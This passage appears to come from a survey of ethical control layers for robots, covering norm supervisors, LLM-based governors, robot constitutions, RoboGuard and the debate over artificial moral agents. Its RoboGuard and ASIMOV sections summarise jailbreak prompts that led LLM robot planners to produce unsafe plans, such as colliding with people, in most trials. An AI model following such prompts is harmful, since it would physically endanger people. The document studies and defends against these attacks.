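A supervisor that removes actions one at a time doesn't plan ahead. Neufeld notes that it prevents immediate violations and that the theorem prover adds computing time. The policy has no information about the norms. In later tests, the group made squares with power pellets off limits, and Pac-Man won only about 14 percent of its games, partly because the policy kept favouring moves that the supervisor had removed. Sometimes the best remaining move was to stop, so Pac-Man stood still until a ghost caught it.

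Neufeld (2022) responded in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* by using the supervisor during training as well. The theorem prover checks each action the learner tries, and the learner receives a punishment if the action breaks a norm. The method balances avoiding violations and winning the game as separate objectives, and it worked whatever the size of the punishment.

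Many basic methods for safe reinforcement learning have trouble with duties that arise only after a violation, such as a duty to reduce the damage, according to an article on AIhub. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes a method that covers such duties, along with exceptions and time limits, by training the learner to minimise penalties for violations. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) describes algorithms for use on the finished policy before anyone uses it. One checks whether the policy has the right obligations, and another modifies it if it doesn't.

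### Correcting an action instead of removing it

Pac-Man has five possible actions, so the supervisor can check them all. A robot that can drive at any speed has infinitely many. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter that adjusts the policy's action $u_{\text{base}}$ as little as possible:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\left[\lVert u-u_{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\eta\,\Psi(x,u)\right]$$

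Here $\Psi$ measures how badly action $u$ would break the norms in situation $x$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. The filter doesn't need access to the policy's internals.

Suppose the policy selects a speed of 1 metre per second near a person, and the norm allows at most 0.6. Let $\Psi$ be the excess speed. With $\eta=0.4$, the filter reduces the speed only to 0.8, which still breaks the norm. The speed falls to 0.6 only if $\eta$ is at least 0.8. The filter penalises violations but doesn't rule them out, so designers would still need a hard limit for anything that must never happen.

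The framework also adds up violations over time into a total called "mechanical guilt". This total could reveal that a robot often drives slightly too close to people, even if no single pass would justify a veto. Batzorig and colleagues support the framework with mathematical results and illustrative examples, which don't establish how well it would work on a real robot.

### A learned score for danger

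In all these designs, people define what counts as a violation. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a governor for a robot arm that leaves this judgement to a language model instead. The governor reads a written description of the next task and calculates a risk score. If the score is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe pose.

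The designers trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of actions that are labelled morally acceptable or unacceptable. For each task, the model produces two probabilities that add up to 1. One is $p_{\text{unsafe}}$, the probability that the task is unacceptable, and the other is the probability that it is acceptable. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the pair, the risk is

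$$R_e=0.6\,p_{\text{unsafe}}+0.2\,(1-\max\mathbf{p})+0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{p}),$$

and the arm proceeds if $R_e<\tau$. The second term is meant to capture the model's uncertainty and the third the spread between the two probabilities. The designers chose the weights empirically.

The following examples use the sample variance, which fits the range of scores in the paper.

| $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ | Danger term | Uncertainty term | Variance term | $R_e$ |
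|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.624 |

With only two probabilities, each determines the other, so all three terms depend on $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ alone. Their total, $R_e$, always rises with $p_{\text{unsafe}}$, so any threshold on $R_e$ gives the same decisions as some threshold on $p_{\text{unsafe}}$. The uncertainty and variance terms therefore make no decisions possible that $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ alone would not. They also work against each other, because the variance is greatest when the model is most confident.

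### How often the governor's model is wrong

The model classified 2,782 descriptions and got about 73 percent right. It wrongly accepted 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable tasks (about 33 percent) and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (about 22 percent).

A conservative safety filter, which is how the designers describe the governor, should miss fewer violations than this, even if it wrongly stops more tasks. A lower threshold $\tau$ would shift the errors in that direction. The paper gives no value for $\tau$, so the error rates of the complete governor are unknown.

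The model also overfitted, meaning it fitted the training examples too closely. Its loss, a measure of average error, fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on those examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on examples kept back for checking. This type of loss grows quickly when a model gives wrong answers with high confidence, and the uncertainty term can't detect those mistakes.

The simulated tasks involved different levels of danger and closeness to people, and tasks that could cause physical harm consistently got higher scores. But the governor scored only the text description of each task. It would give "hand over the scissors" the same score whether the person reaching for them was a surgeon or a toddler, unless the description included this detail. The labels are also limited because they come from general judgements about everyday conduct, not from people who had watched a robot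 arm work. A task such as lifting a heavy box over someone's head can be morally unremarkable and still be dangerous.

The designers didn't test the governor on a real robot or compare the arm's behaviour with and without it. They intend the governor to work alongside ordinary physical safety controls and acknowledge that it needs visual and motion data. The safe pose also needs testing, since an arm holding a hot pan or supporting a patient may not be able to move into it safely.

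### Keeping moral reasoning apart from the task

GRACE, another recent architecture, combines learned risk assessment with explicit reasoning about obligations. Batzorig and colleagues write that it separates normative reasoning from instrumental optimisation (finding the most effective way to achieve a goal) so that people can interpret and contest its decisions.

In a hospital, one part of a robot with this separation might rule out entering a ward while patients are asleep, and another part would find the quickest permitted route. A nurse who disagreed with the rule could challenge it without arguing about route planning, and developers could change it without retraining the planner. If the robot had been trained on a single reward that combined speed with consideration for patients, nobody could identify the rule.

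The Pac-Man tests show a drawback of this separation, since a policy that ignores the norms can keep favouring forbidden options. The learned part may also remain hard to contest. The nurse could dispute the rule about sleeping patients much more easily than a neural network's estimate that a patient was asleep.

### Constitutions for robots

When a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, plans a robot's actions, designers can give it rules in plain English. A robot constitution is a list of such rules placed at the start of the model's prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to generate constitutions automatically and a benchmark, ASIMOV, to test them.

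The team at Google DeepMind started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change in the image. The model then wrote desirable and undesirable instructions for a robot in that scene, and rules to prevent the undesirable ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. The team also generated questions from hospital injury reports and science fiction.

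To improve a rule, a model generates a situation in which following the rule would have bad results, then writes an amendment. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. An amendment allows the robot to minimise harm instead. The process can repeat until the model finds no more problems.

The benchmark compares a model's judgements of whether an instruction violates the constitution with human judgements. The team tested 339 constitutions, first under normal conditions and then with a prompt that reversed what the model treated as good and bad.

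| Constitution | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", amended once (2 rules) | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution (128 rules) | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The team's main result is 84.3 percent with a constitution, against 58.6 percent without one, but most of that gain comes from the reversed condition. Under normal conditions, the best generated constitution improved the result by only about 4 percentage points, and two rules did slightly better than 128. The comparison is also inexact because the model without a constitution had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question.

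Ten rounds of amendments raised the average of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7 to 81.3 percent, but lowered the average of Asimov's laws. They also made constitutions much longer. The best one has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before use, and few would carefully check one this long. A 32-rule version with about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3 percent, which seems a much better compromise.

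The effect of a rule also depends on the model that applies it. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7 to 87.6 percent but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6 to 92.0 percent. In a live demonstration, a model with a constitution correctly objected to cutting a hand with a knife. It also objected to cutting a banana, which it classified as fragile, and an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count the banana as a failure of common sense but accept that people disagree about the egg.

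A constitution in the planner's own prompt is built into the controller. The team also proposes an independent "safety brain", a separate ethical layer that would check instructions on their way to the robot's body. The team hasn't built this system and has only tried out the checking step, so the benchmark measures how well a model judges instructions, not whether a robot would avoid harm.

### RoboGuard

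In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present RoboGuard, a separate component that they built and tested on a robot. It works in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model turns general rules into specific ones. The designers give it three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. It also receives a list of the robot's abilities and an up-to-date map of places, objects and people. It doesn't receive the user's request. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies to the map, then writes the results in temporal logic, which can express conditions over time. For example, if there has been a chemical spill in the laboratory, it might write

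$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto(laboratory)},$$

which means that the robot must never go to the laboratory. RoboGuard combines all such conditions into one specification, $\phi_{\text{safe}}$.

In the second stage, an ordinary algorithm translates the robot's plan into the same logic and checks it against $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. If the plan complies, the robot can carry it out; otherwise, the algorithm returns the safety specification instead. Ravichandran and colleagues say that the result follows the original plan as closely as possible, but their published algorithm accepts or replaces the whole plan, so it doesn't keep the harmless steps of a plan it rejects.

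RoboGuard's second stage provably always enforces the safety specification $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model wrote the right specification, and this is where the failures occurred. In some tests, for example, RoboGuard had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

### What the trials measured

The team tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. They ran 210 trials per method, using ten wordings of each behaviour in each of three simulated environments. Most methods used prompts written to get past the planner's own safeguards.

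| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, simulation | 1.3% unsafe | 0.2% unsafe |
| Most effective prompts, simulation | 92.3% unsafe | 2.3% unsafe |
| Most effective prompts, real robot | 100% unsafe | 0% unsafe |
| Safe tasks, simulation and real robot | 100% completed | 100% completed |

The reduction from 92.3 to 2.3 percent is large, and the comparison uses the same planner with and without RoboGuard. RoboGuard made much less difference for plain requests, because the planner already refused nearly all of them. The harmful behaviours all began with a harmful request, so the trials don't measure how often RoboGuard would catch planning mistakes made in response to harmless requests.

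In the office simulations, 4.3 percent of attempts succeeded with the step-by-step reasoning and 12.8 percent without it. When the team made the model's output more random, the success rate without the reasoning rose to 25.7 percent, while the rate with it stayed at 4.3 percent.

The trial on a real wheeled robot used 35 harmful requests for each method and ten safe tasks. Even with zero failures in 35 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With only ten safe tasks, the true rate of false vetoes could be as high as about 26 percent. The safe tasks were also easy to approve, since they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. A request to carry a kitchen knife to a cook would have been a harder test.

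One trial showed how much RoboGuard relies on the map. The planner received an instruction to find a person and collide with them. Nobody was on the map yet, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a new condition and stopped the robot from driving at them. If the robot had failed to detect the person, RoboGuard would have had no condition to enforce.

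### Whether the checker shares the planner's weaknesses

RoboGuard stopped nearly all the unsafe plans, even though its first stage uses the same model as the planner, GPT-4o, and might have been expected to approve the planner's output. This is most likely because the two copies do different jobs with different information. The planner generates a plan to meet the user's request, while the first stage of RoboGuard never receives the request and only interprets the rules for the current surroundings.

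This gives less protection against mistakes that don't come from the request. If the map leaves out a person, both copies lack that information. If GPT-4o doesn't associate an object with danger, the planner may pick it up and the checker may not write a rule against it. Using a different model as the checker could help identify the dangerous object, but detecting the missing person would require better perception or separate sensors.

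A similar problem affects the ASIMOV benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro helped to write the scenarios and the rules, then judged most of the instructions. Human votes on the answers reduce the risk that the score only reflects Gemini's agreement with its own output, as does GPT-4 Turbo's similar performance on the injury questions. But a danger that Gemini did not generate could be missing from both the questions and the rules, and the score would not show this.

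Sermanet and colleagues also tested a second model as a checker on seven dangerous driving commands, assuming that the main model had already approved them. With no constitution, the checker judged five correctly, and it judged all seven correctly after the team asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. A second model can therefore catch mistakes, but seven examples are too few to estimate how often.

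A learned checker is easier to test than a learned controller. Its task is narrow, so engineers can test it on thousands of labelled cases without moving a robot. The results are only as reliable as the labels, though. The robot-arm governor also missed a third of the unacceptable tasks, even on descriptions from the dataset its designers had chosen.

The Pac-Man supervisor uses no learned judgement, which is possible only because people could define every way of eating a ghost in a maze with five possible moves, whereas nobody could define every way of hurting someone in a kitchen. RoboGuard uses a learned model to interpret the rules and a conventional algorithm to enforce them. If the robot injures somebody, investigators can check whether the person was missing from the map or the relevant condition was missing from $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, provided that the robot recorded both.

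## The argument that ethical requirements are ordinary engineering requirements

Engineers were correcting gaps like those in RoboGuard's maps and specifications long before anyone proposed an ethical robot. Some critics argue from three premises that most of what people want from such a robot is ordinary engineering too.

1. People mostly want an ethical robot to avoid identifiable harms and respect known rules.
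2. Designers can specify these harms and rules in advance, design the robot accordingly and test it.
3. A robot that meets such a specification doesn't also need to reason about right and wrong.

The conclusion is that most of what people want from an ethical robot requires no moral reasoning in the robot. A single hard case doesn't refute this claim, because it allows for exceptions. An opponent has to show that hard cases are common, or serious enough to design for. The robot could still have a separate component that enforces fixed rules.

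### Guards, restricted contexts and moral roles

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) presents a much-discussed version of the argument. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons morally, about more than safety and security, without human input at the time. They examine the reasons researchers give for building such robots and find none good enough.

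One reason given for building moral reasoning into robots is that they can hurt people. Critics reply that lawn mowers, lift doors and ovens can also hurt people, and nobody has tried to build moral reasoning into them. A lawn mower has a guard over its blades, a lift door has a sensor, and an oven has a light that warns of a hot stovetop. If a safety feature isn't enough, people restrict where they use the machine, for example by keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres.

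Restricting the context is also their answer to the claim that robots are becoming too complex for engineers to predict. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can't predict its next move, but this does no harm because it can only play Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment", according to Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines*. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a closed box, so it can't hit anyone with a plate, as a humanoid robot working at a sink might.

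Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that any everyday decision can become morally charged, because whatever the robot does might harm somebody. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this would require moral reasoning in every fridge and kettle, especially if harm includes the misuse of personal data. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from being given a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to behave safely, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing. A life may depend on its advice, but the human operator makes the decision and is responsible for it.

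They use the distinction to argue against the claim that moral machines are inevitable. Robots without a moral role need nothing new, just like the coffee machines hospitals already have. Robots with a moral role have one because people chose to give it to them, and people could choose otherwise.

When a patient refuses a tablet that a robot has brought, the robot can call a nurse, who then keeps the moral role. A robot that instead decides whether to insist has taken over part of that role.

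The philosopher Fabio Fossa, one of eight contributors to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), doubts that people can always keep the moral role for themselves. He argues that if a job requires moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole job gives that judgement to the machine. Corti only assists emergency line operators, but a fully automated line would take over their moral role. Designers could make a machine freeze whenever it faced a moral question, but then it would not be autonomous and fewer people would want it.

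This is right about whole jobs, but designers can often divide a job. A care home can use a robot to carry tablets and leave its staff to persuade patients to take them. Driving is much harder to divide, because there is no time to consult a person when a car has to brake suddenly.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield, another contributor in 2019, thought the moratorium was premature because the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes. He agreed that explicit agents were not inevitable, but wrote that implicit ones were both inevitable and a good thing.

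### Safe robots and ethical robots

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that if the aim is to prevent harm, researchers should call the result a safe robot. They cite the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey, who objects to the way researchers use the word "ethical" and wants them to make "safe" machines. Reiter, Norman and colleagues summarise her reasons in *Artificial Moral Agents*. She argues that a robot doesn't care about human lives and only acts as if it did, and that people always help design or train it, so they can't pass their responsibility to the machine.

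Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, calls the word "moral" a linguistic "trojan horse" because it brings in human concepts that have no counterpart in the computer. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear that users will believe a "moral" robot cares about them, and that manufacturers will profit from this belief. The philosopher Erica Neely is less worried, pointing out that the main ethical theories don't depend on having feelings, so a machine could follow one without anyone pretending that it feels something. These arguments concern what to call the robot, and a different name wouldn't change what it has to do.

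Nobody in this debate thinks ethics is only about safety. Fossa gives the example of a robot that feeds a very weak patient whose judgement is unaffected. She decides to stop eating, but the robot keeps feeding her, which is arguably wrong even though it is physically safe.

In Fossa's example, a specification that covers only physical safety fails, but the engineering argument can still hold. Respect for a patient's refusal is a well-known rule of medical ethics, and designers could require the robot to stop feeding her when she refuses. The argument is therefore stronger if it covers requirements in general, including consent, privacy and dignity, not just safety.

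Winfield argues that a robot that rescues people is more than a safe robot. Someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole keeps the child safe, but he says the act is also moral because of the intention behind it. He grants that robots don't have intentions, but says they embody those of their designers. A lawn mower with a guard embodies its designer's good intentions too, so such intentions don't distinguish a robot that reasons about ethics from one that doesn't.

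Engineering standards already treat ethical problems as design risks. BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016, covers physical harm as well as harm to psychological well-being, society and the environment. Designers identify hazards such as deception or loss of trust, assess the risk and reduce it, as they would for a sharp edge. For instance, if using a robot to deliver medicine might reduce care home residents' human contact, the home could schedule extra staff visits.

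Under IEEE 7000, an international standard from 2021, a design team consults the people the system will affect, identifies and ranks the values at stake, and turns them into requirements that it can trace through the design. Designers can follow either standard without giving the robot any ability to reason about ethics. The standards show that the engineering approach can extend well beyond physical safety, but a team that follows them may still miss something.

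### Sorting the requirements of a care robot

Suppose a care home wants a robot to carry medication to residents' rooms. The table below sorts eleven requirements for the robot by how designers could meet them. It is an illustration, not a complete or tested specification.

| Requirement | Group | One way to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Never press on anyone hard enough to injure them | Physical limit | Weak motors and padded surfaces |
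| Keep medicines away from other residents | Physical limit | Locked drawers |
| Give each medicine only to the right person | Fixed rule | Check the resident's wristband before unlocking the drawer |
| Never exceed the prescribed dose | Fixed rule | Check the record of doses already given |
| Show health information only to authorised staff | Fixed rule | Require staff to log in |
| Don't carry opioids | Limit on use | Nurses deliver them by hand |
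| Don't make deliveries when no nurse is on duty | Limit on use | A nurse has to sign in before the robot will start |
| Respond properly when a resident refuses a tablet | Choice at run time | Keep the tablet locked up, record the refusal and tell a nurse |
| Wake a sleeping resident only if the dose can't wait | Choice at run time | Follow an instruction that the doctor attached to the prescription |
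| Respond to a request for pain relief when no nurse answers | Choice at run time | Give a dose that the doctor has approved in advance, or keep calling |
| Help a resident who has fallen, even during an urgent delivery | Choice at run time | Call for help, stay with the resident and ask staff to collect the medicine |

Seven of the eleven requirements leave the robot nothing to weigh up. A different list would give a different proportion, so this isn't evidence about ethical requirements in general. A companion robot, for example, would probably have far more requirements in the last group.

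The first seven still involve ethical choices, but people make them beforehand. The ban on carrying opioids reduces the risk of theft and overdose, but it could leave a resident in pain for longer while she waits for a nurse. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. The wristband check will fail if two residents have swapped wristbands.

### Moral reasoning or conditional rules?

The last four requirements depend on facts that nobody knows until the robot is at work, such as whether a resident is asleep. Each entry in the right-hand column is still a conditional rule, so the robot has to find out which condition holds but doesn't have to work out why the response is right.

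The philosopher Alejandro Rosas thinks this is enough for the robots people can build today. Such a robot follows rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". Its programmers use ethical principles to write the rules, but the robot doesn't use the principles itself. A cash machine pays out the right amount without representing honesty, and a healthcare robot can respond to a patient's needs in the same way, because its domain is limited and the moral rules are few enough to manage. Rosas even thinks Corti could send ambulances by itself without ethical reasoning, once it recognised heart attacks as well as people do.

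A little notation shows how much the two kinds of robot differ. Let $D$ be the set of situations that the designers considered, and let $r(p)$ be the action they chose for situation $p$. A robot that reasons for itself would instead score each action $a$ by its principles and take the best one:

$$a^*(p)=\arg\max_a V(p,a).$$

For any situation in $D$, the designers could do this calculation themselves and set $r(p)=a^*(p)$. The two robots would then behave identically in $D$ and differ only outside it, where the first robot has no specific rule and nobody has checked whether the second robot's scores make sense.

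SLEEC rules, with their lists of exceptions, are a middle case, because the robot selects a response while it runs but people have done all the weighing in advance. GenEth, a system built by Susan and Michael Anderson, is closer to moral reasoning. Dennis and Slavkovik explain in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that it scores each option on every ethical feature, such as harm or loss of privacy. It then compares the options using a principle learned from the judgements of professional ethicists. It might accept a greater loss of privacy for the sake of safety. GenEth can handle combinations of scores that nobody listed, but people must still identify the features that matter.

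It can be hard to tell from a robot's behaviour whether its program refers to ethical concepts. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that can't avoid a crash, so it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. They class it as a simple explicit ethical agent because it does this to maximise happiness. If a programmer deleted every reference to happiness and left only the instruction to count and swerve, the car would do the same thing. For the engineering argument, whether the program refers to happiness matters less than whether designers could work out and test the choice beforehand.

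Conditional rules are hard to apply when the condition itself requires judgement. A resident with dementia might refuse her tablet because she thinks it is poison. The rule about refusals was meant for people who understand what they are refusing, and no sensor can measure that understanding directly. The robot could refer every doubtful refusal to a nurse, who would do the moral reasoning, but this works only if the nurse answers in time.

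### Situations that nobody foresaw

Scheutz argues that designers cannot specify the harms in advance because the world is "open" and new things keep appearing in it that they could not have anticipated. Built-in precautions prevent harm only in the situations that the designers considered. In one of his examples, a cat jumps onto a stopped robot vacuum cleaner, takes fright when it starts, and sprains its ankle leaping off. In another, a safety feature causes the injury. A warehouse robot's obstacle avoidance detects a worker who is about to dash past, so the robot stops suddenly and the worker runs into it.

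Scheutz also argues that designers can't repair a robot's decisions just by adding rules. Suppose they add a check that blocks forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing, which could also be wrong. So they forbid inaction and have the robot choose the most useful permitted action. Like the Pac-Man supervisor's filter, this leaves the robot with nothing to choose when every action is forbidden. The robot could fall back on the most useful action overall, but its measure of usefulness may not reflect how serious each wrong is. If the designers build moral values into that measure, they have to decide how to combine them with practical factors such as energy use. Otherwise, a robot might wait beside a badly wounded person to save energy instead of carrying them to hospital.

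Scheutz's main example is a care robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. She wakes up in terrible pain and asks for medication. The medicine would not harm her, but the robot has to consult a remote supervisor before giving her any, and the connection is down. Scheutz thinks a human carer would consider how bad the pain was, feel empathy, and ask whether they could later justify breaking the rule. He wants robots to have similar abilities.

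This case is less of a problem for the engineering argument than it seems. Doctors already approve some medicines in advance for patients to take when they need them, and designers could give the robot the same permission. Now that Scheutz has described the situation, it belongs in the specification. But his general point holds, because there will always be other situations that nobody has described.

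Moral reasoning would not necessarily help in those situations either. A vacuum cleaner with a principle against frightening animals would still start if it had not detected the cat. Scheutz sets aside the question of how a robot would recognise that a situation is morally charged, and he acknowledges that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of.

Dennis and Slavkovik take a more moderate position. They think it is clearly better to build implicit ethical agents, because designers can evaluate the moral choices during development and give assurances about what the machine will do. Industrial robots and driverless trains have been able to kill people for decades, but they operate in separate spaces that only trained staff may enter. Driverless cars and care robots share space with the public. People can also buy general-purpose software and use it for tasks its developers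 never considered. Dennis and Slavkovik conclude that explicit ethical agents are the only option where the setting is too unpredictable or complex.

Another option is not to use a robot there at all. Formosa and Ryan reply that this can have serious drawbacks. Robbins suggested confining driverless cars to special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside the zones would then depend on human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous. Even inside a zone, a car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get in. The choice is easier for the care home, which could keep the robot in the corridors and have staff take the medicine into the rooms.

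### Values that differ between patients

Designers may also be unable to specify what a particular patient values, because they haven't met her. The researcher Adam Poulsen argues that good care depends on decisions carers make with each patient. He therefore wants care robots to make some ethical choices while they run, within limits the designers set. He would exclude surgical robots, since a change of plan during an operation could injure the patient.

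In Poulsen's approach, safety always takes priority. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that stops when something is close in front of it. If the user is impatient and wants more freedom, the wheelchair can let her control its speed and direction. If she is about to hit something, it locks her out of the controls and drives itself again.

The wheelchair doesn't need moral reasoning to do this, only a rule that lets the user steer whenever she asks to, unless a collision is close. Poulsen's point about individual values is stronger than his example. One resident may like the medicine robot to chat and remind her about her tablets, while another finds this patronising. Staff could record such preferences as settings when each resident moves in. But settings work less well for someone who wants company on some days but not others, and doesn't say which.

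Poulsen reports that, in a study with 102 participants, a care robot that adapts to its user's values was found to be acceptable and usable. This is evidence for personalised care, but it doesn't show that the robot has to reason about ethics to provide it, because a robot could also adapt through settings or by learning habits. Rosas thinks implicit ethics is enough in narrow domains, except when a robot has to make patients feel cared for in a way related to friendship. He thinks this might need some moral reasoning to balance the goals of treatment against the patient's feelings.

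### Three cases where safety is not enough

Formosa and Ryan give the widest defence of moral machines. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but reject the view that no machine should make moral judgements. They think a robot may need to do so in three kinds of case:

- *Harm through inaction.* A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't try to rescue someone who falls in.
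- *One person's safety against another's.* A robotic triage nurse may have too little medicine for everyone who needs it.
- *Safety against another value.* A patient may refuse medicine that would be good for her.

They add a condition, which is that leaving the judgement to a person must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reject all three. Designers could deal with the river by adding safety features or building a separate rescue robot. The other two cases arise only if people allow machines to decide alone, which the law could forbid. Sison and Redín see little to gain from giving moral decisions to machines that can't take responsibility for them, however fast the machines are.

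A separate rescue robot would still need instructions, but they could be as simple as throwing a float and calling for help. The Andersons imagine a harder case, in which a robot is minding a young child. The child runs towards the road as a car approaches, and the robot can stop him only by pushing him over. A rule against pushing children would be wrong here. Designers could write an exception for greater dangers, but the robot would then have to predict and compare two harms, much as Vanderelst and Winfield's layer does.

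For triage, hospitals can agree on priorities in advance, and a robot could apply them as rules. Rosas similarly suggests that cars in unavoidable crashes should follow what the law requires, without any moral reasoning of their own. Keeping a person in charge is also realistic in triage, where there are often minutes to spare, but not in emergency braking, so a law requiring human control would in effect ban driverless cars. Formosa and Ryan think such cars could save thousands of lives a year. The disagreement here is more about whether people should use the machine than about what engineers can specify.

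More capable robots would face fewer of these conflicts. Formosa and Ryan report that Miller and colleagues argued that Winfield's robot, which could not save both proxy humans from the hole, needed to be more capable rather than "more ethical". A faster robot might well have saved both. Formosa and Ryan reply that no robot can be fast enough for every emergency, and that some robots must still choose whom to save.

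The two sides also draw opposite lessons from a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking. A woman has had a few drinks at home when her partner becomes violent, and she can't escape because the car won't start. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use this case to illustrate how hard it is to program a machine to prevent misuse. But the lock applies a fixed rule without any moral reasoning, so the example counts at least as much against fixed rules. Formosa and Ryan would prefer a car that could judge the situation. Such a car would have to find out that she was in danger, however, and an emergency override that alerted the police might work just as well.

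### Run-time choice without a separate layer

These replies are arguments against either the claim that avoiding harm and respecting rules is most of what people want, or the claim that designers can settle the requirements in advance. They are all compatible with the claim that a robot can meet a well-specified and tested requirement without moral reasoning.

| Reply | What it denies | What it supports |
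|---|---|---|
| Scheutz: the world is open | That designers can specify the harms in advance | Moral reasoning at run time, integrated into the whole control system |
| Dennis and Slavkovik: some settings are too unpredictable | The same, but only for those settings | Moral reasoning at run time where implicit ethics isn't possible |
| Poulsen: patients value different things | That designers can specify good care for each patient | Limited choice at run time, with safety taking priority |
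| Fossa and the Andersons: ethics is more than safety | That avoiding harm is most of what people want | Wider requirements, and choice at run time if designers can't settle them beforehand |
| Formosa and Ryan: safety is sometimes not enough | That safety is enough, and that restricting the context always works | Moral judgement at run time in some machines |

These are mostly arguments for choice at run time, and they give little support to a separate layer. Scheutz wants moral abilities "deeply integrated" into the robot's architecture, which is close to the opposite of a separate layer. In Poulsen's wheelchair, the safety system overrides the ethical choice, whereas an ethical layer would normally have final authority over the controller. Formosa and Ryan mention Arkin's governor as an early example of a moral machine, but their three cases don't depend on where the judgement takes place.

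Only Dennis and Slavkovik give a reason to separate ethical decisions from the rest of the system. They prefer model checking as a method of formal verification, and it works well if an ethical decision agent sits on top of the system and receives information the system has already processed. This reason applies to anything that makes the ethical decision, including a fixed set of rules. A designer could therefore agree with every reply in the table and still build the reasoning into the controller, or reject them all and still add a separate monitor.

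The published debate remains unsettled. Reiter and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and classed one (by Formosa and Ryan) as openly supporting moral machines, two (by Amanda Sharkey and by van Wynsberghe and Robbins) as opposing them, and seven as neutral. One person selected the papers by following citations, so the counts are weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole. Reiter and colleagues suggest that such machines may be most useful for helping people make ethical decisions. In the care home, the robot could tell the nurse why a resident had refused her tablet and how long the dose could safely wait, and the nurse would decide what to do.

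## Whether an ethical layer adds safety beyond specification and testing

A care home could test whether its medicine robot needs an ethical layer by running the robot with and without the layer and counting the harmful actions. But if removing the layer also removed the rules about doses, consent and privacy, the comparison would measure the benefit of having those rules at all, which critics of ethical layers don't dispute. They think engineers can get that benefit through ordinary specification and testing.

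A fair comparison needs two robots with the same sensors, written requirements and amount of testing. Engineers build the requirements into one robot's controller and put them in a separate layer in the other.

### What failure-free trials can show

Suppose a robot gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on $p$, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate that would make a clean run only 5 percent likely:

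$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could be as high as about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. The approximation behind these figures is poor for very small numbers of trials, but the exact equation still works. Vanderelst and Winfield published five runs of each NAO experiment, and five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. For the 750 correct SLEEC tests, the limit is 0.4 percent.

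These limits apply only to conditions like those in the trials. The SLEEC tests left out perception, so the 0.4 percent limit doesn't apply to a robot that has to recognise pain through a camera.

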